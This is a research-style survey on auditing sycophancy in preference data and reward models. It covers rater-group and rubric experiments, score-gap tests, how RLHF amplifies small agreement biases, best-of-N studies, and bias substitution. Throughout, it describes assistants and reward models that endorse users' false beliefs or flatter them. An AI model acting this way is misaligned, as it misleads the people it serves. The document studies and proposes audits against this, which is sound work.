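5. They assign each rater at random to a bare question ("which is better?"), a rubric, or a rubric with time and tools for fact-checking.
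6. They distribute the pairs at random so that each one is judged in all nine combinations of rater group and instructions. With two sources, this gives 18 margins.

Privacy rules limit which production prompts outside raters may read, so the production sample may not be fully representative.

Hiding the source keeps specialists from going easy on their client's product, but raters will probably still notice that the responses in HH-RLHF, which dates from 2022, are clumsier than a current model's. The researchers can measure how well raters tell the two apart by asking them at the end to guess which conversations were recent.

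Each rater gets only one set of instructions because somebody who has read a rubric can't go back to judging without it. Assigning the instructions at random makes their effect easy to interpret. The effect of the rater group is harder to interpret because researchers can't randomly assign who is a cardiologist and who is a crowdworker. Specialists also differ from crowdworkers in age, pay and experience of rating, and the design can't separate the effects of these differences from the effect of expertise.

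The fact-checking condition tests whether raters who prefer a response that agrees with a false claim don't know the claim is false, or know and like the response anyway. If the margin on invalid factual claims disappears once raters have ten minutes and a search engine, ignorance was the main cause, and the company can reduce the problem by paying for more time. If the margin persists, better-informed raters won't help much. Raters should log what they looked up, and they shouldn't check claims with a chatbot, which may agree with whatever they suggest. Fact-checking will do little for moral claims, where Chatbot Arena had its +23.4% margin.

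The cell in which crowdworkers judge HH-RLHF pairs under the bare instruction also serves as a check on the method. It roughly repeats the original task, so its margin should be close to the one in the original labels. If it isn't, crowdworkers or the way they work has probably changed since 2022, and the researchers should compare the other cells with the new margin.

Having every group judge the same pairs also prevents ties from distorting the comparison between groups, because two responses that agree equally with the user are tied no matter who judges them. The comparison needs fewer pairs as well. If crowdworkers and specialists pick different responses in 30% of untied pairs, and ties are as common as in HH-RLHF, detecting a 5-point difference takes about 2,270 pairs judged by both groups, compared with about 3,720 per group if they judge separate pairs.

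Shared pairs don't remove every grading error. If the grader scores warmth as agreement, and crowdworkers like warmth more than specialists do, that difference will look like a difference in how much the two groups like agreement. Having people score a subsample for agreement is also the remedy here.

### What public pairs alone can show

Half of the cells use only public pairs, so a university group could fill most of them now without any company's cooperation. It would have to pay raters, and it could hire specialists with backgrounds similar to those of a company's own. The results would show whether specialists and experts have a smaller margin than crowdworkers on the same invalid claims, and whether a rubric or fact-checking shrinks it further. If all three groups had similar margins, a company could no longer dismiss the public finding just because its raters are professionals.

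Public pairs can't show how the same people would judge a company's own material. Researchers can partly address this by keeping the public prompts and having current models write new responses. Comparing the old pairs with the new ones would show how much newer responses change the margin, but not how much a company's prompts would change it.

### Dividing the gap between raters and materials

The full study allows a simple decomposition, illustrated here with four of the cells and invented margins on invalid claims. "Production raters" are specialists working under the company's rubric, while the crowdworkers get only the question.

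| | Crowdworkers | Production raters |
|---|---|---|
| Public pairs | +10% | +4% |
| Production pairs | +7% | +2% |

The top-left cell resembles the public data as they are, and the bottom-right cell resembles the production data. The margin falls by 8 points between them. An analyst can get from one to the other by two routes. Changing the raters first lowers the margin by 6 points, and changing the materials then lowers it by another 2. Changing the materials first lowers it by 3 points, and changing the raters then lowers it by 5. Neither order is more correct, so the usual choice is to average them:

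Raters: ½ × [(10 − 4) + (7 − 2)] = 5.5 points
Materials: ½ × [(10 − 7) + (4 − 2)] = 2.5 points

In this example, about two thirds of the 8-point fall comes from who judged the pairs and how, and the other third from what they judged.

The rater effect is 6 points on public pairs and 5 on production pairs. The 1-point difference is the interaction, which is small enough here that the averages describe the data well. But suppose the margins were +10% in three cells and +2% for production raters on production pairs. The formula would assign 4 points to raters and 4 to materials, although changing only the raters or only the materials has no effect. This could easily happen, since a cardiologist may be no better than a crowdworker at spotting a false claim in an old HH-RLHF conversation about car repairs, but much better when the prompts are about the heart. The study should therefore always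 report the four margins beside the decomposition.

Interactions are also harder to estimate than the averaged rater effect. With equal numbers of independent judgments in the four cells, the interaction's standard error is twice as large, so measuring it as precisely takes four times as much data. A study of realistic size could detect the 8-point interaction in the second example but not the 1-point interaction in the first.

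The rater part in this example still combines the effect of the people with the effect of their instructions, but the other cells can separate the two. Suppose the margin on public pairs is +10% for crowdworkers with the bare question and +6% with the rubric, and +9% for specialists with the bare question and +4% with the rubric. The same averaging assigns 4.5 of the 6 points to the rubric and 1.5 to the people. A company with these results could get most of the benefit by giving its rubric to crowdworkers, who are cheaper.

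Real data need a model that allows for the habits of individual raters and the peculiarities of individual pairs. A mixed-effects model does this. For pairs whose responses differ in agreement, a simple version is

P(rater j picks the more agreeable response in pair k) = σ(β₀ + β₁S + β₂R + β₃SR + u_j + v_k)

S is 1 for a production pair and 0 for a public one, R is 1 for a production rater and 0 for a crowdworker, and β₃ is the interaction between them. u_j is rater j's leaning towards agreement, and v_k covers everything else about pair k that makes the agreeable response more or less attractive. The model treats both as random draws from bell curves centred on zero and estimates the curves' widths. Including u_j accounts for the clustering of choices by rater discussed earlier. Without v_k, a few pairs in which the agreeable response is simply much better could be mistaken for an effect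 of the materials.

The two groups also disagree more on some pairs than on others. Doctors and crowdworkers may judge a false claim about drug interactions differently, for example, but agree on one about the Great Wall of China. The model should therefore let the rater effect vary from pair to pair, or the interval around β₂ will be too narrow. To convert the results back into margins, analysts should average the predicted probability w over raters and pairs in each cell, compute M = (1 − t)(2w − 1) as before, and decompose the four resulting margins.

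### How crowdworkers and experts judge the same responses

MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 response pairs, is the best public resource for comparing rater groups. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), two crowdworkers and two experts with graduate degrees in the relevant field judged each pair, giving an overall preference and separate ratings for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that raters' preferences diverged on about 39% of MultiPref pairs.

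Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, compared crowdworkers and experts directly. The two experts on a pair disagreed with each other 50.1% of the time, so Jha focused on the 2,885 pairs where the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The groups gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these pairs and picked opposite winners on 9.2%. These are probably the easier pairs, so Jha treats 9.2% as a minimum. Across the whole dataset, the share of pairs with opposite winners ranges from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on how ties within each group are broken.

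Some of this is noise, because two separate pairs of crowdworkers would also sometimes pick opposite winners. Jha did not look at which response agreed with the user. The reversals alone would put the experts' margin 18 points below the crowdworkers' if the experts chose the less agreeable response in every reversal, but would not change the margin if the reversals went equally often in both directions.

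Anyone could narrow this range without collecting new preferences by running Bhattacharjee and colleagues' published grader on MultiPref. The result would be useful for claims in general, but there would be few examples of invalid ones. If MultiPref resembles HH-RLHF, with claims in about 36% of prompts, and if 5% of those are invalid, only about 190 pairs would involve an invalid claim. Few other datasets would help. Jha could not use PRISM, where only one participant rated each conversation, or HelpSteer2, which doesn't identify its raters.

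A company's choice of raters can make a practical difference, even though Jha's two groups ranked the six models in MultiPref identically. Jha estimates an 86% probability that changing the raters would alter at least one place in a ten-model ranking. Reward models also learn from individual pairs, where disagreements between raters don't average out as well as they do in a ranking.

AI judges can't simply replace the experts in a relabelling study. Jha tested three open-weight models, and all three agreed with the crowdworkers' majority more often than with the experts', by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. Swapping the order of the two responses reversed the models' choice in 24% to 45% of pairs.

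*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence on agreement. In this study, raters coded AI responses to distressed Reddit posts for "endorsement", meaning agreement with the poster's account of what caused the problem or who was to blame. Two annotators from a university counselling programme coded 60 responses, and 94 American adults coded the same responses and others with a simplified version of the rubric. Both trained annotators marked 30 instances of endorsement, and a majority of the lay raters caught 18 of them, or 60% (95% interval 42% to 75%). The lay raters' rubric specifically asked them to look for endorsement, so giving crowdworkers a rubric may not be enough for them to catch it reliably.

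Chi and colleagues had prompted the model to write some responses as a close friend and others as a therapist. The friend's responses endorsed the poster's view more often, but the lay raters rated the two styles about equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4. This suggests that laypeople often overlook endorsement, but not that they seek it out.

The trained annotators' verdicts are an imperfect standard. They agreed with each other only moderately on endorsement (kappa 0.40, interval 0.04 to 0.64), and endorsement is sometimes right, as when somebody really has treated the poster badly. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) provides weaker evidence for the same conclusion as Chi and colleagues. Where experts considered responses dismissive, at least one crowdworker saw validation or understanding in 48% of the conversations,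 but a single unusual crowdworker was enough for a conversation to count.

Experts may recognise a fault and still share the public's tastes. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), both therapists and general users rated AI-written answers above those written by therapists on every dimension. The AI answers may have been better, and nobody showed that they were sycophantic. But the result is a reason not to assume that professional training makes people immune to a fluent and encouraging tone.

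Even if the experts agree closely, they may share a bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that strain from shared working conditions can push raters in the same direction, so that quality checks based on their agreement miss the bias. A relabelling study can reduce this risk by hiring through more than one vendor and keeping sessions short.

### Judging answers to one's own problems

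Relabellers, however expert, are not the users who held the beliefs. A user may be hurt or angry when a response says they treated their sister badly, but a relabeller has no personal stake in it. Relabelled production pairs could therefore have a small margin even if the users who wrote the prompts strongly favoured agreement.

The best-known evidence that users favour sycophantic responses is *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), by some of the researchers who wrote *ELEPHANT*. In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves as the poster in a conflict where members of a Reddit forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and read a response that either took their side or didn't. In another, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. In both, participants rated the sycophantic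 responses 9% higher in quality, and their stated likelihood of using the model again was 13% higher. *Science* published a version in 2026 with three experiments and 2,405 participants, who rated the sycophantic responses 9% to 15% higher in quality, according to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, got a different result. In their experiment, 1,510 American adults each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much money to share with a stranger, how much to invest or how large a tax bill would be. Participants said which way they were leaning and then, for most of the decisions, talked to one of two chatbots. Both chatbots had ordinary instructions, but one was also told to help people feel confident in their leaning. Participants found this more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful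 (by 0.07 points on a five-point scale) and slightly less enjoyable (by 0.03 points). They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, but that difference was not statistically significant at the 5% level.

The two results are compatible because the experiments compared the sycophantic models with different alternatives. In the own-conflict experiment, Cheng and colleagues instructed the other model to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so participants were in effect choosing between support and condemnation. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic. About 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning, against 77% for the more sycophantic version. They conclude that people don't want more sycophancy than they already get, which doesn't imply that people dislike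 it.

The studies also differed in subject matter. Cheng and colleagues' participants were defending their own conduct. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants had just formed a leaning about a task that often involved real money and sometimes had a correct answer, so they had more reason to want information than comfort.

Another reason for caution about the own-conflict experiment is that Cheng and colleagues deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts, so nobody knows which participants were in the wrong. The result shows that people like support for their own side, but some of that support may have been deserved.

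Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, instructed a single model to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic, or gave it no special instructions. About 200 people discussed policy questions with one of these four versions, and about 200 others got feedback from one of them on emails they had written. Participants found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, but they did not rate either sycophantic version significantly above the one without special instructions. Each study had roughly 50 people per version, so moderate differences could have gone unnoticed. Still, the pattern fits both of the larger studies. People seem to rate a response lower when it pushes back, but not much higher when it flatters them more than they are used to.

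Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, had 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI on personal topics and choose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic AI, compared with the third expected from random choice. The neutral AI avoided taking sides, which probably made it less agreeable than an ordinary product. People who chose the sycophantic AI tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one more often cited objective advice.

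A relabelling study should report the agreement margin separately for pairs in which one response agrees with the user and the other objects. The margin treats these pairs the same as pairs in which both responses agree but one is warmer, and these experiments suggest that people react quite differently to the two. Otherwise, a company whose models rarely challenge anyone could report a small margin that is weak evidence of how its raters would judge a challenge. The study should also use the question that the company's own raters see, because "Which is better?" and "Which would you rather keep talking to?" may produce different winners.

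Researchers can also directly measure how much people's preferences depend on whether the belief at stake is their own. They would recruit people willing to bring a question or conflict of their own, show each person two responses and record which one they prefer. Strangers would then judge the same pairs. The difference between the two groups' margins in favour of the sycophantic response estimates the effect of having held the belief. Researchers could use it to judge how much relabelled production data understate the degree to which users reward sycophancy. Sycophantic responses had the same 9% advantage in both of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, which may mean that people who only imagine being the user respond much like the real one. But the experiments used different conflicts and formats, so the match may be a coincidence.

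### Rubrics are not neutral

If a company's raters work from a rubric rather than answering a bare question, the study has to test the rubric too. In the experiment described earlier, Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model using AI-written rubrics and found that the wording of the rubrics changed how sycophantic the model became.

For each prompt, the model wrote several responses and an AI judge scored them under one rubric. Each response then got a training signal based on how it compared with the others:

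A = (r − μ) / (s + ε)

r is the response's score, μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the scores for that prompt, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes responses with a positive A more likely. Because of the division by s, small differences in scores can have a sizeable effect, so a rubric that consistently gives the agreeable response a fraction of a point more can still change the model.

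The 2.95-point gap reported earlier is the difference after 1,000 training steps. On average, the model then agreed inappropriately with 39.88% of test prompts under rubrics that emphasised a value and 36.93% under rubrics that emphasised its opposite. The figure under a neutral judge was 37.89%, so emphasising a value added about 2 points. The gap was only 0.34 points after 10 steps and 1.66 after 500, and it was still growing when training stopped. Supportiveness had the largest gap, at 5.98 points. Its rubric rewarded responses that "validate" the user's views and penalised responses that challenged them.

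These figures describe a trained model's behaviour, so they can't go into the decomposition above, which concerns raters' choices. An AI judge may also follow a rubric more literally than a tired person would. To test cheaply whether human raters respond to the same wording, a relabelling study could give half of the crowdworkers the supportiveness rubric and the other half its opposite.

The main study needs at least two rubrics. One should be the company's own, word for word. The other should come from an outsider and ask about accuracy, usefulness and clarity without mentioning support or flattery. If the company's rubric produces a larger margin on invalid claims than the outsider's, its wording is part of the problem, and the company can fix the wording more easily than it can replace its raters.

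If a rubric tells raters to penalise sycophancy, a low margin mostly shows that they followed instructions. It is still a fair description of the company's production data if the company collected that data under the same rubric. But it isn't evidence that the raters themselves dislike sycophancy, and it can't be used to predict the margin in data the company collected before it added the instruction.

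The valid claims in the sample show whether such an instruction works as intended. Suppose it lowers the margin on invalid claims from +10% to −5%, as it should, but also lowers the margin on valid claims from +14% to −1%. The raters are then penalising agreement with valid and invalid claims alike, and an assistant trained on their choices could start contradicting users who are right.

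## Testing a company's reward model directly

Relabelling shows how raters choose, but a reward model trained on their choices may favour agreement more or less than they did. An auditor can test the reward model directly, which requires less access than most studies of raters. The auditor writes the prompts and responses and the company returns a score for each response, so nobody has to read users' conversations.

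### Building the test pairs

Each test item starts from a question with a known answer, such as whether the Great Wall of China is visible from space. The auditor writes a true response T and a false response F, matched in length, tone and confidence, and pairs each with three versions of the prompt. In the neutral version, the user only asks the question. In the second, the user adds that they believe the true answer, and in the third, that they believe the false one.

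This gives six scores per question. Training on pairs fixes only the differences between scores for the same prompt, so the auditor should never compare raw scores across prompts. Two differences matter most:

G_valid = r(T) − r(F), when the user believes T
G_invalid = r(F) − r(T), when the user believes F

Each is the agreeing response's score minus the disagreeing response's score. Suppose the reward model adds an amount a for agreeing with the user and an amount c for being correct. Then G_valid is a + c and G_invalid is a − c, so

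a = ½ × (G_valid + G_invalid)
c = ½ × (G_valid − G_invalid)

If G_valid is 2.0 and G_invalid is −1.0, then a is 0.5 and c is 1.5. This reward model scores the correction above the false agreement, so it would pass a test that only checked which response scored higher. But agreement still adds 0.5 to a response's score, and on a harder question, where c might be only 0.3, the false agreement would score higher than the correction.

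Reversing the user's stance also cancels differences in how well the two responses are written. If F is better written, G_invalid rises and G_valid falls by the same amount, so a doesn't change. This works only if the wording stays the same under both stances, so the main pairs can't contain phrases like "you're right". The auditor can test such phrases separately. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, also recommends reversing the user's position, using questions with known correct answers, and measuring agreement and correctness separately.

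Moral claims can't be checked against a list of correct answers, but the auditor can still test for sycophancy by telling the same quarrel from each side. For example, one prompt could come from a woman who lent her sister money, and the other from the sister who never repaid it. If the reward model scores "you were in the right" above "you were in the wrong" for both women, it favours whoever is asking.

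In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on five public reward models, using questions from four knowledge and reasoning benchmarks. For each model, they kept only the questions it got right under the neutral prompt, then added a right or wrong suggestion from the user.

| Reward model | Follows a wrong suggestion | Follows a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
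| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | over 99% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |

AllenAI's reward model would look nearly perfect in a test where users were always right. DeBERTa's row is harder to interpret. It ranked the right answer first on all of these questions when they were asked neutrally, but only 60% of the time when the user suggested that answer. Some of its 63% may come from unstable scores rather than from agreement with the user. An audit can reduce this problem by asking each neutral question in several wordings and keeping only the questions that the reward model gets right every time. It should report the discarded questions too, since users are misled just as much when the reward model can't reliably identify the right answer.

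The same study shows why the two responses must match in length and confidence. When the correct answer opened with an admission of uncertainty, the reward models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. Several newer reward models also penalised length so much that they scored short wrong answers above longer correct ones. Real corrections tend to be longer and more hedged than agreement, so a reward model could score them low for their length or hedging, even if it doesn't reward agreement.

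Fein and colleagues also tried to remove the bias by deleting the direction in the model's activations that corresponded to agreement. They could not reduce agreement with mistaken users without losing something useful, such as agreement with users who were right. A company that reports a fix should therefore report both columns again.

### From scores to probabilities

A score gap is hard to interpret until the auditor converts it into a probability. For a reward model trained with the equation given at the start, σ(gap) is the predicted chance that a rater picks the agreeing response, so a gap of 0.2 gives 55%. Because these pairs have no ties, the matching agreement margin is 2σ(0.2) − 1, or about +10%. Averaging this margin over all pairs on invalid claims gives a result on the same scale as the margins in the preference data.

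The conversion from score gaps to probabilities depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score doesn't change the rankings but turns a probability of 55% into 60%, and a company may well rescale its scores before training. The auditor should ask for the raw scores, or for a few thousand comparisons that the reward model did not train on, with the raters' choices. With those comparisons, the auditor can fit P = σ(k × gap) to the raters' choices and use the estimated k to convert the gaps in the test pairs.

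### How training amplifies a small advantage

A 55% preference may sound harmless. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show how much difference it can make after training. They analyse an idealised version of reinforcement learning, in which the company maximises

average reward − τ × KL(trained model, starting model)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. It is zero when the trained model gives every response the same probability as the starting model. The KL penalty τ sets how strongly training keeps the trained model close to the starting model. Shapira and colleagues use its inverse, β. The best solution multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(r/τ), then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

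Let A be 1 if a response endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects it. On a given prompt, training changes the rate of endorsement by

Cov(A, e^(r/τ)) / average of e^(r/τ)

where both the covariance and the average run over the starting model's responses. Sycophancy therefore rises exactly when endorsing the user's belief goes together with a higher reward weight. If training is gentle (a large τ), the change is approximately Cov(A, r)/τ, and its direction depends only on which kind of response has the higher average score.

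Suppose the starting model endorses a false belief in 30% of its responses, an endorsing response always scores 0.2 higher than a correcting one, and τ is 0.1. Training multiplies the odds of endorsement by e^(0.2/0.1), which is e² or about 7.4:

odds before = 0.3 / 0.7 = 0.43
odds after = 0.43 × 7.4 = 3.2
rate after = 3.2 / (1 + 3.2) = 76%

So a reward model that predicts a 55–45 split among raters can produce an assistant that endorses the false belief three times in four. The figure would be 54% with τ at 0.2 and 96% with τ at 0.05. It also depends on the starting rate. A model that initially endorsed the belief in 2% of its responses would reach 13%, and one that never endorsed it would stay at zero. An auditor therefore can't forecast the assistant's behaviour from the score gap alone.

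The average gap can even have the wrong sign. If, in the same example, one correction in twenty were good enough to score 0.6, while the other corrections scored zero and endorsements scored 0.2, endorsements would still have the higher average. But the weight e^(r/τ) grows so fast with the score that the few excellent corrections would outweigh the endorsements, and endorsement would fall from 30% to 13%. The audit should therefore report the whole distribution of scores for natural responses, especially its upper end.

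A similar reversal can happen between the raters' choices and the reward model. The reward model fits the log-odds of each choice, and a rare lopsided defeat can move the average log-odds more than many narrow wins do. Suppose that, on one prompt, 90% of the agreeing responses each beat a correction 60% of the time, and the other 10%, which are absurd, win only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall, a margin of +8%. But the average log-odds are slightly negative (−0.09), so a reward model that fitted the choices perfectly would give agreeing responses a lower average score than the correction. A positive margin in the data is therefore good evidence that the reward model is biased, but the company still has to test the model directly.

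Shapira and colleagues tested three public reward models, with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, on factual questions that included a mistaken guess or a challenge from the user. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses instructed to support the user and 64 instructed to correct them. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the supporting responses had the higher average score.

That figure is more confounded than one from the design described above would be. As the paper acknowledges, the two instructions also change the style of the responses, and the researchers did not control for length or sentiment. In one of their sample prompts, the user asks for the assistant's favourite colour and guesses blue, which isn't really a false belief. On most prompts, the corrections scored higher. Still, the prediction about direction held up. When the researchers used a reward model to select among another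 model's responses, selection increased sycophancy on the prompts where support had scored higher and reduced it on the others.

### Letting the reward model choose

Best-of-N tests the reward model on responses that an assistant actually produces, rather than on pairs an auditor wrote by hand. The auditor collects natural prompts containing invalid claims, samples perhaps 32 responses to each from the company's model as it was before preference training, and has a grader whose accuracy has been checked mark which responses endorse the claim. The reward model then selects the response it scores highest among N. With 32 scored responses per prompt, the auditor can calculate the result for every N up to 32 without sampling again.

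The result is a curve of endorsement against N. If the starting rate is 30% and the reward model is indifferent to endorsement, the curve stays at 30%. If it always scores endorsement higher, the rate at N = 8 is 1 − 0.7⁸, or 94%, and if it always scores correction higher, the rate is practically zero. In the notation of Shapira and colleagues, the change is exactly

N × Cov(A, U^(N−1))

where U is the share of the starting model's responses that score no higher than the one in question. As N grows, only responses near the top of the ranking count, so best-of-N picks up the rare excellent corrections that an average gap misses.

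The auditor should look at the curve for each prompt as well as the overall curve. If selection increases endorsement on half of the prompts and reduces it on the other half, the overall curve may be flat even though endorsement substantially affects the reward model's scores.

### Two tests at Anthropic

The 2023 paper by Sharma, Tong and colleagues, which analysed HH-RLHF, also tested the reward model behind Claude 2. The researchers sampled 32 responses per prompt from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful, and used the reward model to select the highest-scoring one. For comparison, they used the same reward model but added an exchange to the start of each conversation in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees.

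The plain reward model consistently selected more sycophantic responses than the version with the truthfulness request. Best-of-N selection with the plain model still made the assistant less likely to change its answers to suit the user or to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the assistant repeated such mistakes more often and tailored its feedback more to what the user hoped to hear. Best-of-N and full training used different starting models and prompts, so the results don't contradict each other. But they show that a company can't treat a drop in sycophancy under best-of-N selection as proof that training will reduce it.

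The team also wrote prompts around 266 common misconceptions. Claude 2's reward model scored a convincing sycophantic response above a bare correction 95% of the time. This is weaker evidence of sycophancy than it seems, because people had written the corrections without any explanation, whereas each sycophantic response was the one that another Anthropic reward model scored highest out of 4,096 samples. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher than the sycophantic response, though on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic response still scored higher 45% of the time.

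In a last experiment, a model instructed to be sycophantic wrote 4,096 responses to each misconception, and Claude 2's reward model selected one. For the hardest misconceptions, the selected response was sycophantic about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for an ideal selector that chose a truthful response whenever there was one. So in about half of these cases, the reward model selected a sycophantic response when a truthful one was available.

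All this concerns a reward model from 2023. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) tested a much newer reward model that was the size of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and that Anthropic had trained to be helpful, honest and harmless. The paper studies disempowerment, in which a conversation leads someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that are not really their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values.

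Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 3,600 conversations in which the next response could be disempowering, for instance because the user asks the assistant to confirm a claim or decide for them. The researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 respond ten times to each conversation, under instructions that encouraged disempowerment, and kept 360 of the ones that most often led to disempowering responses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 responses to each of these, and Opus 4.5 marked which responses were disempowering.

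Best-of-N with the standard reward model did not substantially change the rate of disempowering responses. To show how far selection could have moved the rate, the researchers also plotted two artificial selectors, one that always avoided a response marked as disempowering and one that always chose one. They conclude that the reward model neither strongly encourages nor strongly discourages disempowerment on these prompts.

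It is the most informative published test of a recent company reward model, but it is only indirect evidence about sycophancy. Firmly telling a user that they treated their brother badly could count as disempowering, because it makes the judgment for them, but it is the opposite of sycophantic. The prompts were also synthetic and chosen to be difficult. The researchers found their grader noisy, sometimes giving different marks to responses with no apparent difference. Random marks would flatten the standard reward model's curve but not the curves of the artificial selectors, which are built to follow the marks. The wide gap between the selectors' two curves therefore doesn't show that the grader was good enough to detect a real preference.

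### Why a fixed test set can mislead

A company that finds an agreement bonus will want to remove it. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that stops training from increasing endorsement. It subtracts an agreement penalty from the score whenever a response endorses a false claim. In the worked example, the penalty is 0.2 and endorsement stays at 30%. The company could then rerun the auditor's test pairs and report that the bias is gone.

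*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) shows why that report would be weak evidence. The features of a response tend to occur together. If a reward model stops rewarding one, training can push the assistant towards another that it still rewards. The test set may not show this shift, because it contains the same responses as before.

They demonstrated the effect by training Llama 3.2 3B against a public reward model, with and without a penalty for long responses. Under the strongest penalty, responses shrank from 204 to 170 tokens (words or word fragments) on average, as intended. But the model's expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a company that tested only those would have missed the problem. Without the penalty, confidence and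 trivia accuracy stayed where they had been before training.

Sycophancy did not change significantly in this experiment, so nobody has yet shown that fixing another bias makes an assistant more sycophantic in this way. It could plausibly happen through response length, however. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight models to forum posts by people whom other users had judged to be at fault. Responses that endorsed the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for model and prompt. Penalising length could therefore favour endorsement, and penalising endorsement could make responses longer.

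Their re-test of a published correction for length bias shows how an overall statistic can hide bias. When all prompts were pooled, the correction cut the average correlation between response length and score from 0.32 to 0.04. But within individual prompts, three of the five reward models ended up with a stronger correlation than before, now in favour of short responses. Training compares responses to the same prompt, so the correlation within prompts is the one that affects the assistant.

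The paper also proves that a fixed test set can't guarantee a successful correction, though it doesn't prove that such tests usually mislead. It constructs four cases that differ only in the starting model, and every score on the test set is identical across them, even if the testers know the true quality of every response. After training, one assistant has improved, another has improved but picked up a new bias, a third has swapped one bias for another without improving, and the last has become worse because the correction removed something useful.

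The remedy is to test the responses that the corrected reward model leads to. Lamparth and colleagues recommend using best-of-N or a short training run, from at least two different starting models, and measuring length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed had enough evidence to show that it worked. For a sycophancy audit, this means repeating best-of-N with newly sampled responses after every change to the reward model.

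### Turning a reward model into a rubric

Even an audit that tracks several features can miss one that nobody thought to track. OpenAI has published a way of searching for such features. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, describe ARGO (Automated Rubric Grader Optimization), which looks for a written rubric that makes an AI judge reproduce a reward model's choices. Its objective is

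minimise, over rubrics, the average of KL(P_RM, P_judge)

P_RM is the reward model's probability that one response beats the other, and P_judge is the judge's probability when it follows the rubric. If the reward model gives 90% and the judge 85%, the divergence is about 0.01. If the judge gives 60%, it is about 0.23. The rubric therefore has to match both which response the reward model favours and how strongly.

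ARGO searches by reinforcement learning, in a loop of four steps:

1. A language model writes a batch of candidate rubrics, free to use any criteria.
2. The judge applies each rubric to a set of response pairs, and the rubric's score is its agreement with the reward model.
3. Training makes the language model more likely to write rubrics like the high-scoring ones.
4. The system reviews the latest attempts and rewrites the language model's prompt to reflect what worked.

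OpenAI applied this to two reward models. One had learned from population A, a general group similar to ChatGPT users, and the other from population B, experts with more knowledge of OpenAI's policies. The rubric for A put relevance and concrete output first, and gave them high value even in responses with minor inaccuracies. The biases it listed included a confident tone that confirms the user's view and "taking the user's premise as valid rather than questioning it". The rubric for B stressed accuracy and exact instructions, and penalized validation that didn't fit the context. Sodhi and colleagues describe A's pattern as "mild sycophancy".

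This is the closest any company has come to saying that its users' preferences contain the bias found in public data. But it does not test transfer, because ARGO does not separate valid claims from invalid ones. Sodhi and colleagues also do not say whether OpenAI used either reward model to train an assistant it released.

Sodhi and colleagues warn against reading the contrast between A and B as one between users and experts. The two populations saw different prompts and responses, so the rubrics reflect those differences as well as any difference in taste. OpenAI could partly separate these effects by having both reward models score both sets of pairs and running ARGO on all four combinations, for little more than the cost of computing. The separation would be imperfect because each reward model would have to score material unlike its training data.

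The language model that writes the rubrics may also mention sycophancy because it is a well-known fault. The auditor can check this easily by deleting the lines about premises and confirmation and measuring how much the judge's agreement with the reward model falls. If it barely falls, those lines described little of what the reward model prefers. If deleting a line does lower agreement, the auditor can then write test pairs for that line, with versions in which the claim is valid and versions in which it is invalid.

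For population A, rubrics trained on the reward model's labels were about 76% accurate, compared with about 64% for rubrics trained on the users' own choices and 50% for guessing. Sodhi and colleagues think the reward model smooths out noise in the users' choices, leaving a clearer pattern for a rubric to capture. That is plausible, but it also means the rubric describes the reward model better than it describes the users. The rubric also gets about a quarter of the reward model's choices wrong, and sycophancy could be more or less common among those.

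### What the scores leave open

Testing a reward model doesn't prove whether its raters were biased, because the model can add bias they never had or lose some that they did have. The three Skywork models in the table above used the same training pipeline but different underlying language models, and they followed wrong suggestions 24%, 31% and 43% of the time. Each was tested on the questions it could answer, so the comparison is rough. In the Anthropic study, the reward model looked neutral about disempowerment, although users' thumbs ratings in the same paper leaned towards it.

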